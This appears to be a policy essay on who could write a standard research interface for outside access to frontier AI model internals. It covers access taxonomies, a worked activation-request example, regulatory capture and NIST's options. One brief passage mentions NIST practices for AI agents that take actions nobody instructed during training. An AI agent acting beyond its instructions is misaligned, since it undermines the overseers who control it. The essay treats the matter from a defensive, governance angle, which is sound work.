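# Who could set the standard for research interfaces to frontier AI models

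## What would a standard research interface specify?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Most are large language models, which take in text and produce text. Their developers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, generally keep their best models on their own machines. Everyone else uses the models through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that one program uses to send requests to another. Deeper access is at the developer's discretion, and developers differ in whom they allow to study their models, how closely and for how long.

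A research interface is the set of calls and conditions through which an outside researcher queries, inspects or modifies a model that stays on its host's machines. If every developer offered the same one, a researcher could write an experiment once and run it on every frontier model. No such standard appears to exist yet. Government institutes in the United States and Britain, international standards committees, the developers' own industry association, open-source projects, evaluators and the European Union could each plausibly write part of it. Which of them should do so depends a good deal on what it would have to contain.

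### Why a chat window is not enough

A chat window takes one message at a time and returns text, but many experiments need thousands of identical requests, which calls for an API. A chat product also adds instructions and safety filters that the user cannot see or switch off, so an odd result may come from these rather than from the model.

An ordinary API fixes the first problem and sometimes part of the second, but still gives mainly black-box access, meaning inputs and outputs only. There are far more possible inputs than anyone can try, and the output text shows what a model did but not why. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a well-known 2022 essay, attributed a model's strange behaviour to a kind of training called reinforcement learning from human feedback. After publication, its author learned from several credible sources that the model had never had that training, which ruled out that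 explanation.

A few terms cover most of what a deeper interface could offer:

- Tokens are the words and word fragments in which a model processes text.
- Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training and then applies to every input.
- Activations are the numbers each layer of the model computes for one particular input.
- Log-probabilities are the logarithms of the chances the model assigns to each possible next token.
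- Steering means changing activations while the model runs, to push its output in a chosen direction.
- Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights.

A model's internals are its weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A researcher who can read the activations can train a probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict, for example, whether a statement is false, regardless of what the model then writes. If she can also change the activations, she can test what causes a behaviour by setting one component to zero (ablation) and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

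Some outside researchers mostly want to use frontier models to speed up their own work, and a good commercial API with fewer refusals would be enough for them. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a forum post from summer 2026, distinguishes this use from studying the models themselves, for which fine-tuning and access to internals matter much more. A research interface is for researchers who want to study the models.

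### The research API proposal

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) is still the fullest account of what such researchers lack. It divides access into five kinds: sampling (sending prompts and reading outputs, with or without their probabilities), fine-tuning, inspecting internals, modifying internals, and "meta" access, which covers information about training data and architecture as well as related models to compare. It then classifies 66 AI safety papers by the access each used.

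In 32 of the papers, the researchers or their employer had built the model. Another 22 papers used open-source models, six used an API alone, and six combined these types of access. Five of the six API-only papers were evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. None of the 25 papers on interpretability (the study of how models work inside) or the 19 on alignment (the attempt to make models behave as intended) relied on an API alone. The sample leans towards industry because the search started from the publications of five AI organisations and then followed citations. I doubt this explains the lack of API-only papers in those two fields, because an API that returns only text and probabilities cannot support work on activations.

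In their twelve interviews, seven researchers, all with academic posts, described access as a main factor in which projects they took on. Eight complained of missing information, such as which model they were querying or how the developer had trained it. Some evaluators were fairly content with sampling, apart from the cost, but interpretability researchers were not; one said that at the current level of understanding "you'd need everything". The interpretability researchers disagreed about whether an API could ever serve them safely. One thought a researcher could map where a model stores a fact without seeing the raw numbers, while another expected any such service to reveal the number and size of the model's components.

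Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build a "research API" with these features on top of ordinary sampling:

- more information about each model, including its training data and fine-tuning;
- output probabilities and a choice of sampling algorithm (the rule that picks the next token);
- stable versions that remain available after newer models come out;
- fine-tuning, with the details of the procedure disclosed;
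- families of models that differ in one respect, such as size.

More sensitive access would go only to more trusted researchers, and an independent board might decide who qualifies.

Inspecting and modifying internals was deliberately left off that list, because internals are sensitive and the methods for studying them were immature. The second reason is now weaker. In 2023 one interviewee said that no interpretability technique was mature enough to run on the largest models, but by November 2026 OpenAI had agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyse its models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Internals are still sensitive, because, as Bucknall and Trager warn, an outsider with comprehensive access to activations can approximately reconstruct the weights, which developers most want to protect. A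 standard written now would need to include calls for accessing internals and a way to limit their use.

### Access levels AL1 to AL3

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes a coarser scheme for third-party evaluators, organisations separate from the developer that test its models. The scheme is meant to clarify what counts as "appropriate" access, which the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for but doesn't define. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to work, and includes everything in the level before.

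| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Queries before release; versions saved during training; versions without training to refuse; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions); topics in and out of the training data; assertions about internal test results; description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
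| AL2, grey-box | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, choice of sampling algorithm, log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Adds tool configurations, sampling settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days |
| AL3, white-box | Adds full activations, gradients and raw output scores; fine-tuning towards a custom objective; direct access to the safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the datasets, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

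(Gradients measure how a small change in each weight would alter the model's error on a task.)

The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" for developers. AL3 was further off, since the paper reports that external evaluators had not piloted white-box access on any closed model as of January 2026. Even the time allowance was longer than in existing practice, where outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

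The levels are a useful but unfinished vocabulary. Charnock and colleagues list some activations under grey-box access in their overview of access methods, but leave activations out of their definition of AL2. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the same three labels but includes selected activations in AL2. It also includes the weights themselves in AL3, which the original definition does not. Two organisations could therefore sign an agreement for "AL2 access" and then disagree about whether it covers activations.

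The levels also fit some researchers badly. An academic who wants one layer's activations from a model already on sale does not need unreleased versions or the details of safety filters. If she has to qualify for AL3 to get the activations, she must request the most sensitive package to use a small part of it. A standard would do better to define each kind of access separately, as the older taxonomy does, and keep the levels as shorthand for common bundles.

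### The four parts of the standard

A standard research interface would have four parts. A shared vocabulary would define the terms. A technical specification would define the call names, data formats and errors used in requests and responses. Access conditions would set out who may make which calls, and under what security, logging and time limits. A conformance test would be a published procedure for checking whether a developer's implementation meets the standard.

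Even plain-text interfaces need a specification. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) sent identical messages to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In its set-up, OpenAI's server kept the conversation history between turns, while Anthropic's received the full conversation again each time. The output limits also differed, at 100,000 tokens a turn for one and up to 128,000 for the other. A competent programmer can bridge such gaps in an afternoon, because text from one model is comparable with text from another. Such gaps are much harder to bridge for activations, though working software exists for models with public weights, notably the NNsight library and the NDIF hosting service.

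There is more to draw on for access conditions. Hurel and colleagues list controls familiar from cybersecurity, including evaluator vetting, session logging, credentials that expire automatically, and "no-export environments" that data cannot leave.

### One request, two developers

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether two models represent internally that a statement is false. She has 1,000 short statements, half of them true, and asks the models' developers, A and B, for the layer 30 activations on each statement.

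The first problem for a researcher requesting data from two developers is ambiguous vocabulary. "Activations at layer 30" could mean the outputs of individual neurons in that layer, the attention pattern (a table of how strongly each token draws on the others), or the residual stream (the running list of numbers that each layer receives, adds to and passes on). Bucknall and Trager list the residual stream separately from activations, but all three are loosely called activations. If one developer sends neuron outputs and the other sends the residual stream, the researcher has two files that look alike but contain different measurements. The developers may also count layers from zero or from one, and layer 30 is halfway through a 60-layer model but a quarter of the way through a 120-layer one. An adequate name would be something like "residual stream after layer 30 of 60, counting from 1".

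A standard interface would state which characters each token covers, because models split text differently. One tokeniser may cut "computation" into "com", "put" and "ation" while another keeps it whole, so the first model returns three lists of activations for the word and the second returns one. With the character positions, a researcher can line up the two sets of activations, or simply use the last token of every statement. Hidden tokens are a harder problem. Developers often insert formatting markers or a system prompt before the user's text, and since each token's activations depend on everything before it, this changes the activations as well as their positions. The interface has to report the extra tokens or allow a run without them.

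A specification would require each developer to declare the numerical format in which the model computed and the format of the file, and it would set a tolerance for differences between repeated runs. Numerical precision is easy to overlook, but the format determines how values are rounded. If the exact value of an activation is 300.7, the common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores it as 300, because between 256 and 512 it can represent only every second whole number. Another 16-bit format, float16, has steps of 0.25 in that range and stores 300.75. The rounding will rarely matter for a probe that separates true statements from false ones, but it can be as large as the effect in an experiment that changes one word and subtracts the two sets of activations.

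Both developers also have to say exactly which model answered. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, found that most developers did not offer sufficiently transparent versioning or stable models, and that this hindered reproducible research. The researcher needs an identifier for one fixed set of weights, not just a product name, and a promise that the version will remain available long enough for someone to repeat the work. She also needs to know about any filters, because if A's safety filter silently drops 40 of her statements, the two sets no longer match.

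A standard would also specify what data the researcher may take away. With 10,000 numbers per statement, a plausible size, her file from one developer would be about 20 megabytes, small enough to transfer easily. But anyone with the file could learn the model's width by counting the numbers in one entry, and Charnock and colleagues count this architectural detail as sensitive intellectual property.

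She may not need the raw numbers, and she cannot subtract A's from B's anyway, because the lists differ in length and position 17 in one model has no relation to position 17 in the other. A common solution is to compare patterns of similarity. If A's activations form a table X with 1,000 rows, one per statement, then K = XXᵀ is a 1,000 by 1,000 table in which each entry measures how similar the model's activations are for two statements. B's table has the same shape whatever the width of B's model, so she can compare the two directly. K is safer to export than X, but it still carries some risk, because its exact values determine the original activations up to a rotation, and if the number of statements exceeds the model's width, the rank of K would reveal that width. A more cautious option is to train the probe on the developer's machines and export only its accuracy.

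Whichever they choose, A and B have to choose the same thing, because a cross-developer study can compare only what the stricter host allows researchers to export. If A exports K and B exports only a probe's accuracy, the study can compare only accuracies.

The other conditions can cause similar problems. Two separate vettings can take months, and if A's access expires before B's begins, the researcher cannot go back to A to correct a mistake. Logs protect the developer, but they also let it see a rival's or a critic's research plan, so the standard should specify who may read them. Permission to export is also separate from permission to publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, from October 2026, describes a contract under which evaluators cannot publish confidential information without the developer's consent. OpenAI told Reuters that it redacts confidential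 material as standard practice and that evaluators may disclose whether there were major redactions.

The remaining piece, the conformance test, is difficult because nobody outside B can see B's model, so a tester has no reference activations to check against. Neither Bucknall and Trager nor Charnock and colleagues propose a test. A partial test could use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Each developer would load the same open-weight model behind its research interface and run a fixed set of prompts, and the tester would run the model independently and compare the results. This would catch a wrong layer, a miscounted token or lost precision, but it would not prove that the same code serves the closed model. To check that, the tester could write the returned activations back into the closed model at the same point, which should leave its output unchanged, and then write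 in zeros, which should usually change it. A dishonest host could fake both results, so this kind of test is much better at detecting mistakes than deception.

### What has appeared since May 2026

In May 2026 Hurel and colleagues, reporting for a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, found no shared international standard for third-party access to frontier models. Much has happened since, but nearly all of it concerns embedded evaluation, in which a few outside organisations work inside a developer with access close to an employee's.

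The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September and signed by more than 100 people, asks for independence, several evaluators per company and openness about the access each receives. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) followed twelve days later. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, calls its list a "minimal starting point". Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that it had begun to give employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit evaluator. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and the evaluator Transluce offer model checkpoints, source code and training data "based on what each evaluation needs" (quoted in ITPro).

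This arrangement may well serve the organisations included in it better than any interface would. It does little for the researcher with 1,000 statements, who is not on any company's list. It also doesn't make results comparable, since each company negotiates its own terms with each evaluator. As of mid-November 2026, there is no sign of a published technical standard that would let her send the same request to both developers.

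## What makes a body fit to set the standard?

A body is fit to set the standard if developers, researchers and governments have good reason to use what it publishes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) judges standard-setting routes by their responsiveness, legitimacy and expertise, and treats capture by industry as a threat to legitimacy. For a research interface, capture needs a separate criterion, because the companies that the standard would constrain also own the models that the body writing it needs to study.

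| Criterion | Questions to ask of a body | Where to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Who may take part? Who votes? Are drafts public? Is there an appeal? | Published rules, membership lists, voting records |
| Technical competence | Have its staff worked with the internals of large models? Can they try a draft on closed ones? | Published experiments, working code, access agreements |
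| Speed | How soon can it publish a first version? How soon can it amend one? | Dates of past projects |
| Exposure to capture | Who controls its access to models, its money, its staff and its first drafts? | Accounts, career histories, drafting records |

These criteria conflict. Fort compared a small group of allied governments, a group that adds China, and the worldwide committee ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. None scored high on all three of her criteria. The small group did well on responsiveness and expertise but badly on legitimacy, and the worldwide committee did the reverse.

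### Who takes part and who decides

The best-known test of procedure comes from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose committee on technical barriers to trade agreed six principles for international standards in 2000. They are used to determine whether a standard counts as international, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *Purpose of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. In brief, they are:

- Transparency: the body publishes its work programme, drafts and results, and leaves time for written comments.
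- Openness: relevant bodies from every WTO member can join on equal terms.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no particular supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile opposing views.
- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets regulatory and market needs and keeps up with the science.
- Coherence: the body avoids duplicating the work of other international bodies.
- Development dimension: the body takes account of what keeps developing countries from taking part.

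*How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) calls this arguably the committee's most important decision in over 20 years. It matters because WTO members must use international standards as a basis for regulation, although they have some choice over which standard to use and how (Wijkström and McDaniels, 2013, *International Standards and the WTO TBT Agreement*). It is doubtful how far that duty would apply to a research interface, because the agreement covers trade in goods, and access to a model on someone else's machines looks more like a service. Even if the duty doesn't apply, the principles are a good checklist for judging whether a body is fit to set the standard.

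The principles also allow a fairly wide range of bodies to qualify. Weiss (2016) argues that under the WTO decision the process makes a standard international, whatever the name of the body behind it. ASTM International, which published his article, benefits from this reading because it is a standards body outside ISO. The reading still seems right, since the principles name no organisation.

In the United States, Circular A-119 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget defines a voluntary consensus body by its openness, balance, due process, appeals process and consensus. Balance means that a broad range of parties participates meaningfully and no single interest dominates the decisions. Consensus means general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. Under the Circular, federal agencies should generally use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless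 using them would be unlawful or impractical.

A committee that admitted delegates from 40 countries could satisfy the WTO's openness principle even if developers employed most of the delegates, but it would fail the American balance requirement. A committee of American companies, universities and charities could meet the balance requirement while giving the rest of the world no say, but it would fail the WTO principles. A body that wants its interface used in several countries should pass both tests.

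Balance is easy to fake if the body counts organisations instead of interests. Suppose a committee has 20 votes. Five belong to developers, four to cloud companies that host or invest in them, and three to trade associations that these companies help to fund. No company has more than one vote, yet 12 of the 20 votes belong to organisations with similar interests. It would be more useful to group the votes by who gains or loses from wider access.

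The researcher with 1,000 statements needs to know whether she can read the draft without paying, whether she can comment as an individual or only through a national delegation, and whether the committee has to answer her. An appeal would be of limited help, because the appeals that Circular A-119 requires are about procedure. She could object that the chair cut the comment period short, but not that the committee was wrong to make activations optional.

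### People who have worked inside large models

The people who write the standard need experience running experiments on model internals, which is how people learn about problems such as ambiguous layer names, hidden tokens and rounding. Without that experience, even skilled standards writers could produce an interface that nobody can use. Published interpretability work and working code are evidence that a body has it.

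People can get much of that experience from open-weight models, but they can't learn from them how a developer serves its closed models. The software that runs a model for many users at once often saves time by storing part of the computation for text it has already processed, such as a system prompt that every conversation shares. When the same text appears again, the software reuses the stored part and doesn't recompute the activations for those tokens. A request for those activations may then return nothing unless the host turns off the reuse. Someone who has only run a small model on a university machine may not think of this.

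In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues address a similar problem for tests of AI models. They first ask who is capable of developing an evaluation, then who among the capable is suitable. One of their criteria is access to models, because some methods have to be worked out on the particular model under test, though they note that outsiders can develop "model-neutral" evaluations without such access. By the same logic, a body without access to closed models could write the vocabulary and a first specification, but it could not finish the specification without a partner that has access.

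Few outsiders have that access, even after the recent agreements on embedded evaluation. A body that lacks expertise can contract experts, as Thurnherr and colleagues describe for government AI safety institutes, but it still needs someone on its own staff who can tell whether their advice is good.

Measuring competence by who has worked at a frontier developer would be a mistake. In seven of the 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), interviewees said that intellectual or social status sways policymakers. According to interviewees, some company executives promote "the builders" as the people who really understand AI and dismiss outside experts as out of date. A body that accepted only former employees of developers as experts would build that bias into its membership.

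### Does a fast field need a fast standard?

International standards are slow, and 36 months is a normal allowance for one project. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lead on its capabilities index changed hands about every seven weeks (the median between February 2024 and June 2026). Thirty-six months is about 156 weeks, so the lead would change about 22 times during one project. (The estimate is rough, because a few long gaps would raise the average interval above the median and reduce the count.)

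A research interface changes very little when a new model takes the lead. The new model may have more layers, wider activations and a different tokeniser, but a sensible specification already requires the host to declare these details. A researcher who used to request the residual stream after layer 30 of 60 might now request it after layer 40 of 80, using the same call. The transformer, the design behind most large language models, dates from 2017, and researchers still describe its successors in terms of layers, attention and a residual stream.

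An interface needs updating when the model architecture changes. In a mixture-of-experts model, each affected layer contains many small networks, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Anyone requesting "the neuron outputs of layer 30" then has to specify which networks they mean and what to return for those that did not run. Hyper-connections, a design that researchers proposed in 2024, replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, so even "the residual stream", which seems like a safe name, becomes ambiguous. Such changes happen much less often than every seven weeks, and most of them call for a new field or definition instead of a new standard.

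Serving software changes quickly, so a standard that prescribes how a host must collect activations may break the next time the software is rewritten. A standard would last longer if it prescribed what the host must return, and within what tolerance, because engineers could then change how the software produces that output.

How quickly a body can amend a standard therefore matters more than how quickly it can produce the first edition. Fort reports that ISO and IEC typically revise standards every five years, although a committee can start sooner. Five years would be too long to wait for a definition of a new kind of layer. A body that can add such a definition within six months, without reopening the rest of the text, is fast enough for most of the specification. Fort herself assigns interface standards to the slow worldwide route because they gain most from broad participation, and gives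 "shared methods for interpretability" as her example.

The access conditions are different because whether a researcher can safely fine-tune a model or switch off its filters depends on what the model can do. Every large jump in capability is therefore a reason to review the vetting and security rules, and Epoch's figure is a fairer measure for this part of the standard.

A slow process also risks being overtaken by private practice. A 36-month project that began now would finish in late 2029. By then, the private agreements between developers and their chosen evaluators would have had three years to become established practice, and the committee might end up writing down a de facto standard that it had no part in choosing. Moving too fast, however, could standardise techniques before they are ready. Fort notes that NIST, the US standards agency, listed interpretability techniques in 2024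 among the topics that needed more scientific groundwork before standardisation. The field has advanced since then, but a first version should probably cover reading and changing activations, which researchers do every day, and leave newer techniques for an amendment.

### How developers could capture the standard

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence through particular mechanisms. Under this definition, a bad rule that officials wrote without industry influence is not capture, and neither is a good rule that a company lobbied for.

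The evidence comes from 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts in government, academia and civil society, mostly in the United States. Experts named agenda-setting in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academia in ten and control of information in nine. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy. The sample was small and not random, it left out current employees of the companies concerned, and the questions were about government policy, not technical standards. The counts show which channels informed outsiders worried about, but not how well each channel works.

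Newer work reaches a similar conclusion. In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news coverage of large AI events for methods of influence and identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage probably misses most of what happens in standards committees, because journalists rarely attend them.

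Developers could put pressure on a research interface project before its first meeting, because the authors need to test their draft on closed models and each developer decides who gets access. An author who hopes to keep her access has a reason to go easy on the company that grants it. A developer can also withhold facts. If it tells the committee that its servers cannot return activations, nobody outside the company can easily check.

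A standards body may depend on members' fees, and evaluators may depend on contracts from the companies they evaluate. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that such contracts give evaluators an incentive to produce favourable results. Academics often need a company's computing power to study large models, and people interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that this steers research towards questions useful to the company.

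Hiring takes longer to have an effect. Few people understand both model internals and standards, and developers can pay them more than a public body can. An official who expects to apply for a job at a developer next year already has a reason to avoid a fight with it. The interviewees disagreed about how much this matters today. One compared AI with the nuclear industry of the 1950s, when few credible experts worked outside the industry.

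Whoever writes the first draft has a large advantage, because everyone else has to argue for changes. One interviewee said that the very early stage of a law, before anything is on paper, is potentially the most important. Another suggested that large companies may want rules that copy their existing practices, which spares them new costs and obliges competitors to catch up. A developer could try this with research interfaces by offering its commercial API as the starting text for the standard. That would be helpful and save months, but it would also make text input and output the default, and anyone who wanted access to model internals would have to justify adding it.

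Taking part in a standards body also takes time. A committee that holds a two-hour call every fortnight for 36 months will spend 156 hours on calls, plus time for reading drafts and travelling. An AI developer can assign an employee to this, but a researcher on a two-year contract will have left before the final vote. Companies can make the problem worse by dragging out the discussion, since delay is harder on volunteers than on salaried staff. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the work of AI standards bodies. The number of participants on each side can also affect the vote, as critics complained when Microsoft's OOXML document format went through ISO/IEC.

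Outsiders other than developers can also distort a standard. NIST once approved Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that many cryptographers believe the US National Security Agency had weakened. But for a research interface, developers have the clearest motive and the most to offer.

### What a captured standard would look like

If a standard for research interfaces were captured, the damage would be in a few clauses. The document might still look respectable, with a long list of definitions, a careful security chapter and the logos of every large developer.

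| Subject | A standard that works | A captured version |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary access | The host must offer every call that the agreed type of experiment needs | Necessary access means sending prompts and reading outputs |
| Internals | The host must return activations from the named layer | The host may return activations where it considers this appropriate |
| Conformance | An outside tester runs a published test | The host declares that it conforms |

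In standards, "must" or "shall" marks a requirement, while "may" only gives permission. Under the captured version, developers A and B could both claim to meet the standard while refusing to return any activations. The researcher would be worse off than before, because either developer could answer her complaint by pointing to its compliance. If A did return activations but took them from the wrong place, no test would reveal the error.

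Capture can also make a standard too strict. In the classic economic account, established companies support heavy regulation because it keeps new competitors out. A standard might require every host to build a high-security facility for visiting researchers, which a large developer could afford and a small one could not. Only three interviewees in Wei and colleagues' study discussed the use of AI policy to affect competition, and most were more concerned about weak rules. Weak rules also seem the more likely danger for a research interface, since the large developers would have to open their own models too.

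### Telling expertise from capture

Developers can fairly reply that a standard written without them would fail. They know how their serving software works, what a call would cost and which data would expose the weights. Wei and colleagues agree that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, particularly where it gives officials technical knowledge. But *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that the dominant companies supplying this expertise have their own interests. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing with a cryptocurrency exchange, whose experts gave helpful information "mixed in with things that fit the company's goals".

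A rule that matches one group's preferences does not by itself prove capture, a point that Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, take from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. For example, a standard that forbids researchers to copy a model's weights would please developers, but it may still be right.

To compare the evidence that each group brings, Tran and colleagues used language models to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 possible US rules and requests for information about AI. At equal comment length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society supplied significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the idea that companies win by overwhelming officials with technical material, at least in public comments. The study did not cover private meetings,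 and a count of citations would miss much of what an engineer can offer, such as a measurement or a piece of code.

Their distinction between "issue advocates" and "honest brokers" is more useful in a committee. An issue advocate brings evidence that narrows the options towards a preferred policy, and an honest broker brings evidence that widens them. Suppose developer A says that exporting activations would let outsiders reconstruct its weights. If A only asks the committee to drop that call from the standard, it is acting as an issue advocate. If it adds that researchers could train their probes on A's machines and export only the probes' accuracy, it is acting as an honest broker, because the committee can then protect the weights and keep the experiment.

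The committee can also check the claim. If A says that returning activations would double its costs, an engineer with no stake in the answer can measure the extra cost on a large open-weight model. The committee can also ask whether A already gives a business partner the same access. It should give little weight to other developers' agreement, because they share A's interest in keeping access narrow, and more weight to the agreement of an interpretability researcher who wanted the call but changed her mind after seeing the numbers. A public drafting record would show who proposed each change and why. If "must" became "may" even though the measurements hadn't shown the claimed cost, capture would explain the change better than expertise would.

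Some claims depend on details of the closed model and can't be tested on an open-weight substitute. An independent tester has to check them on the developer's own machines, with the developer's permission. A body that can't get that permission has to either take the claim on trust or leave the clause in the standard and see whether the developer refuses to implement it.

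## Could NIST and CAISI set it?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency, part of the Department of Commerce. It doesn't regulate AI companies. Its laboratories keep official time, sell samples of known composition so other laboratories can check their instruments, and publish computer-security guidance that companies in many countries follow.

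The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office inside NIST that tests frontier models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. Much writing about it still uses the name CAISI.

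NIST knows how to make standards, and CAISI has worked with closed models. Together they have three ways to set a standard for research interfaces: NIST can write a guideline, give a draft to a formal standards body, or bring other people together to write the standard.

### Guidelines

NIST could set the standard most directly by publishing a guideline. NIST staff publish a draft, anyone may comment, and NIST decides what goes into the final text. Companies are free to ignore the guideline. NIST's guidance on advanced models has mostly appeared in a series numbered NIST AI 800, which began with a July 2024 draft on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The series has since moved on to testing methods. One NIST publication on statistics distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its likely accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, according to the trade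 publication Executive Gov.

New drafts have numbers beginning with SP 2400. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), dated 24 November, opened a 90-day comment period on a CAISI draft about uplift, or how much a model helps people do things they could not do alone.

This route suits a shared vocabulary well. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a glossary meant to give the field a common language and to inform other standards. Earlier editions define white-box, grey-box and black-box attacks by what the attacker knows. A research interface instead needs definitions of what the host must provide, since a researcher may be able to read activations without knowing anything about the training data. NIST has issued editions of the taxonomy between one and two years apart, which is slower than the ideal six months for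 adding a new kind of layer but much faster than ISO's usual five-year revision.

Guidelines could also cover the security part of the access conditions. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, do things nobody told them to do during training or testing. The practices include giving each agent only the access it needs, discarding computing environments after one use, and routing network traffic through a monitored gateway, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A developer could apply nearly the same rules to a visiting researcher's session.

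The practices also came out quickly. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026, according to Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The three agencies published the practices five months later, on 16 October. A data format for activations would take longer, because a mistake in a format breaks code, while a vague sentence in a list of practices usually doesn't.

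NIST's guidelines have some legitimacy because the process is fairly open, but NIST shares little control over the result. The researcher with 1,000 statements can read every draft for free and comment as an individual, even from abroad. But no committee votes on the text and NIST makes the final decision, so a guideline is not a voluntary consensus standard. Researchers and developers outside the United States would be adopting a text that an American agency can change under a new president.

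### Zero drafts

In March 2025 NIST began a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are early but fairly complete drafts of standards that it then gives away. NIST's *Outline* (2025) for one of them, on the testing and evaluation of AI, shows how this works:

1. NIST picks a topic that has enough science behind it, publishes an outline and collects comments, which go on the public record.
2. It writes the full draft and asks for comments again.
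3. It submits the draft to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in the international AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.
4. INCITS/AI may propose the draft as a new international project, and SC 42 may accept it.

After that, the normal ISO process applies. NIST expects to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor" to a national delegation, and it does not plan to maintain the text.

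A zero draft lets a public agency, rather than a developer, write the first version, and the agency has to make its comments public. That protection ends when NIST hands the draft to a committee, which can change "shall" to "may" a year later while NIST can only object along with everyone else. NIST could publish the same text as its own guideline and keep that version intact, but developers would then probably choose the weaker of the two.

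The other difficulty is the level of detail. The outline says the document "will not aim to be specific or technical in nature", because the field is moving too fast. Instead, it clarifies terms. For example, it treats evaluation as the general activity and testing as one method of doing it, and it notes that people in AI use "red teaming" inconsistently. "White-box access" and "activations" also badly need clear definitions, and a zero draft could provide that shared vocabulary.

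A technical specification would depart from this approach. The argument about speed is weaker for an interface, which changes more slowly than evaluation methods. But someone would have to persuade NIST of that, and the pilot's topics don't include an interface.

### Convening

NIST can also get others to write the standard. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from 17 February 2026, launched a programme of this kind for AI agents. Its three strands are helping industry develop standards, supporting open-source protocols, and research on security and identity. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST hosts technical meetings, identifies missing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry's work, while the National Science Foundation, which funds research, invests in open-source projects.

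None of this concerns research access, but a similar initiative could bring together developers' engineers, interpretability researchers and the maintainers of software such as NNsight. A grant could pay for a reference implementation, which is working code that shows how software following the specification should behave. This is the most likely of NIST's routes to produce a technical specification, because the people who run the models would help write it.

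It is also the most exposed to capture. The announcement repeatedly calls for "industry-led" standards. That is reasonable for agents, since companies want one another's agents to work together and lose money when they don't. A developer has no comparable reason to want outsiders examining the inside of its model. If industry led the work on a research interface, companies would be writing the standard meant to constrain them. To prevent this, NIST would have to reserve seats for researchers and pay for their time.

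The announcement also contains the phrase "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier". A body that wants to meet the World Trade Organization's principle of impartiality between countries would do better to avoid such language.

Some of NIST's planned work is closer to a standard for research interfaces. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that, after the May workshop, the agency said it might establish common concepts and practices for tracing and observing what AI systems do, and that it would look at how logging should change. Logs of an agent's actions differ from activations, but anyone writing a common format for either would have to settle many of the same questions, such as how to identify the model version and who may read the record.

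### Testing whether an interface conforms

NIST has long run conformance tests, and it also accredits testing laboratories. In its Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program, encryption software processes inputs that NIST supplies, and the outputs must exactly match the expected ones. NIST could run the open-weight test of a research interface in the same way, by publishing the prompts, the expected activations and the rounding error it would tolerate.

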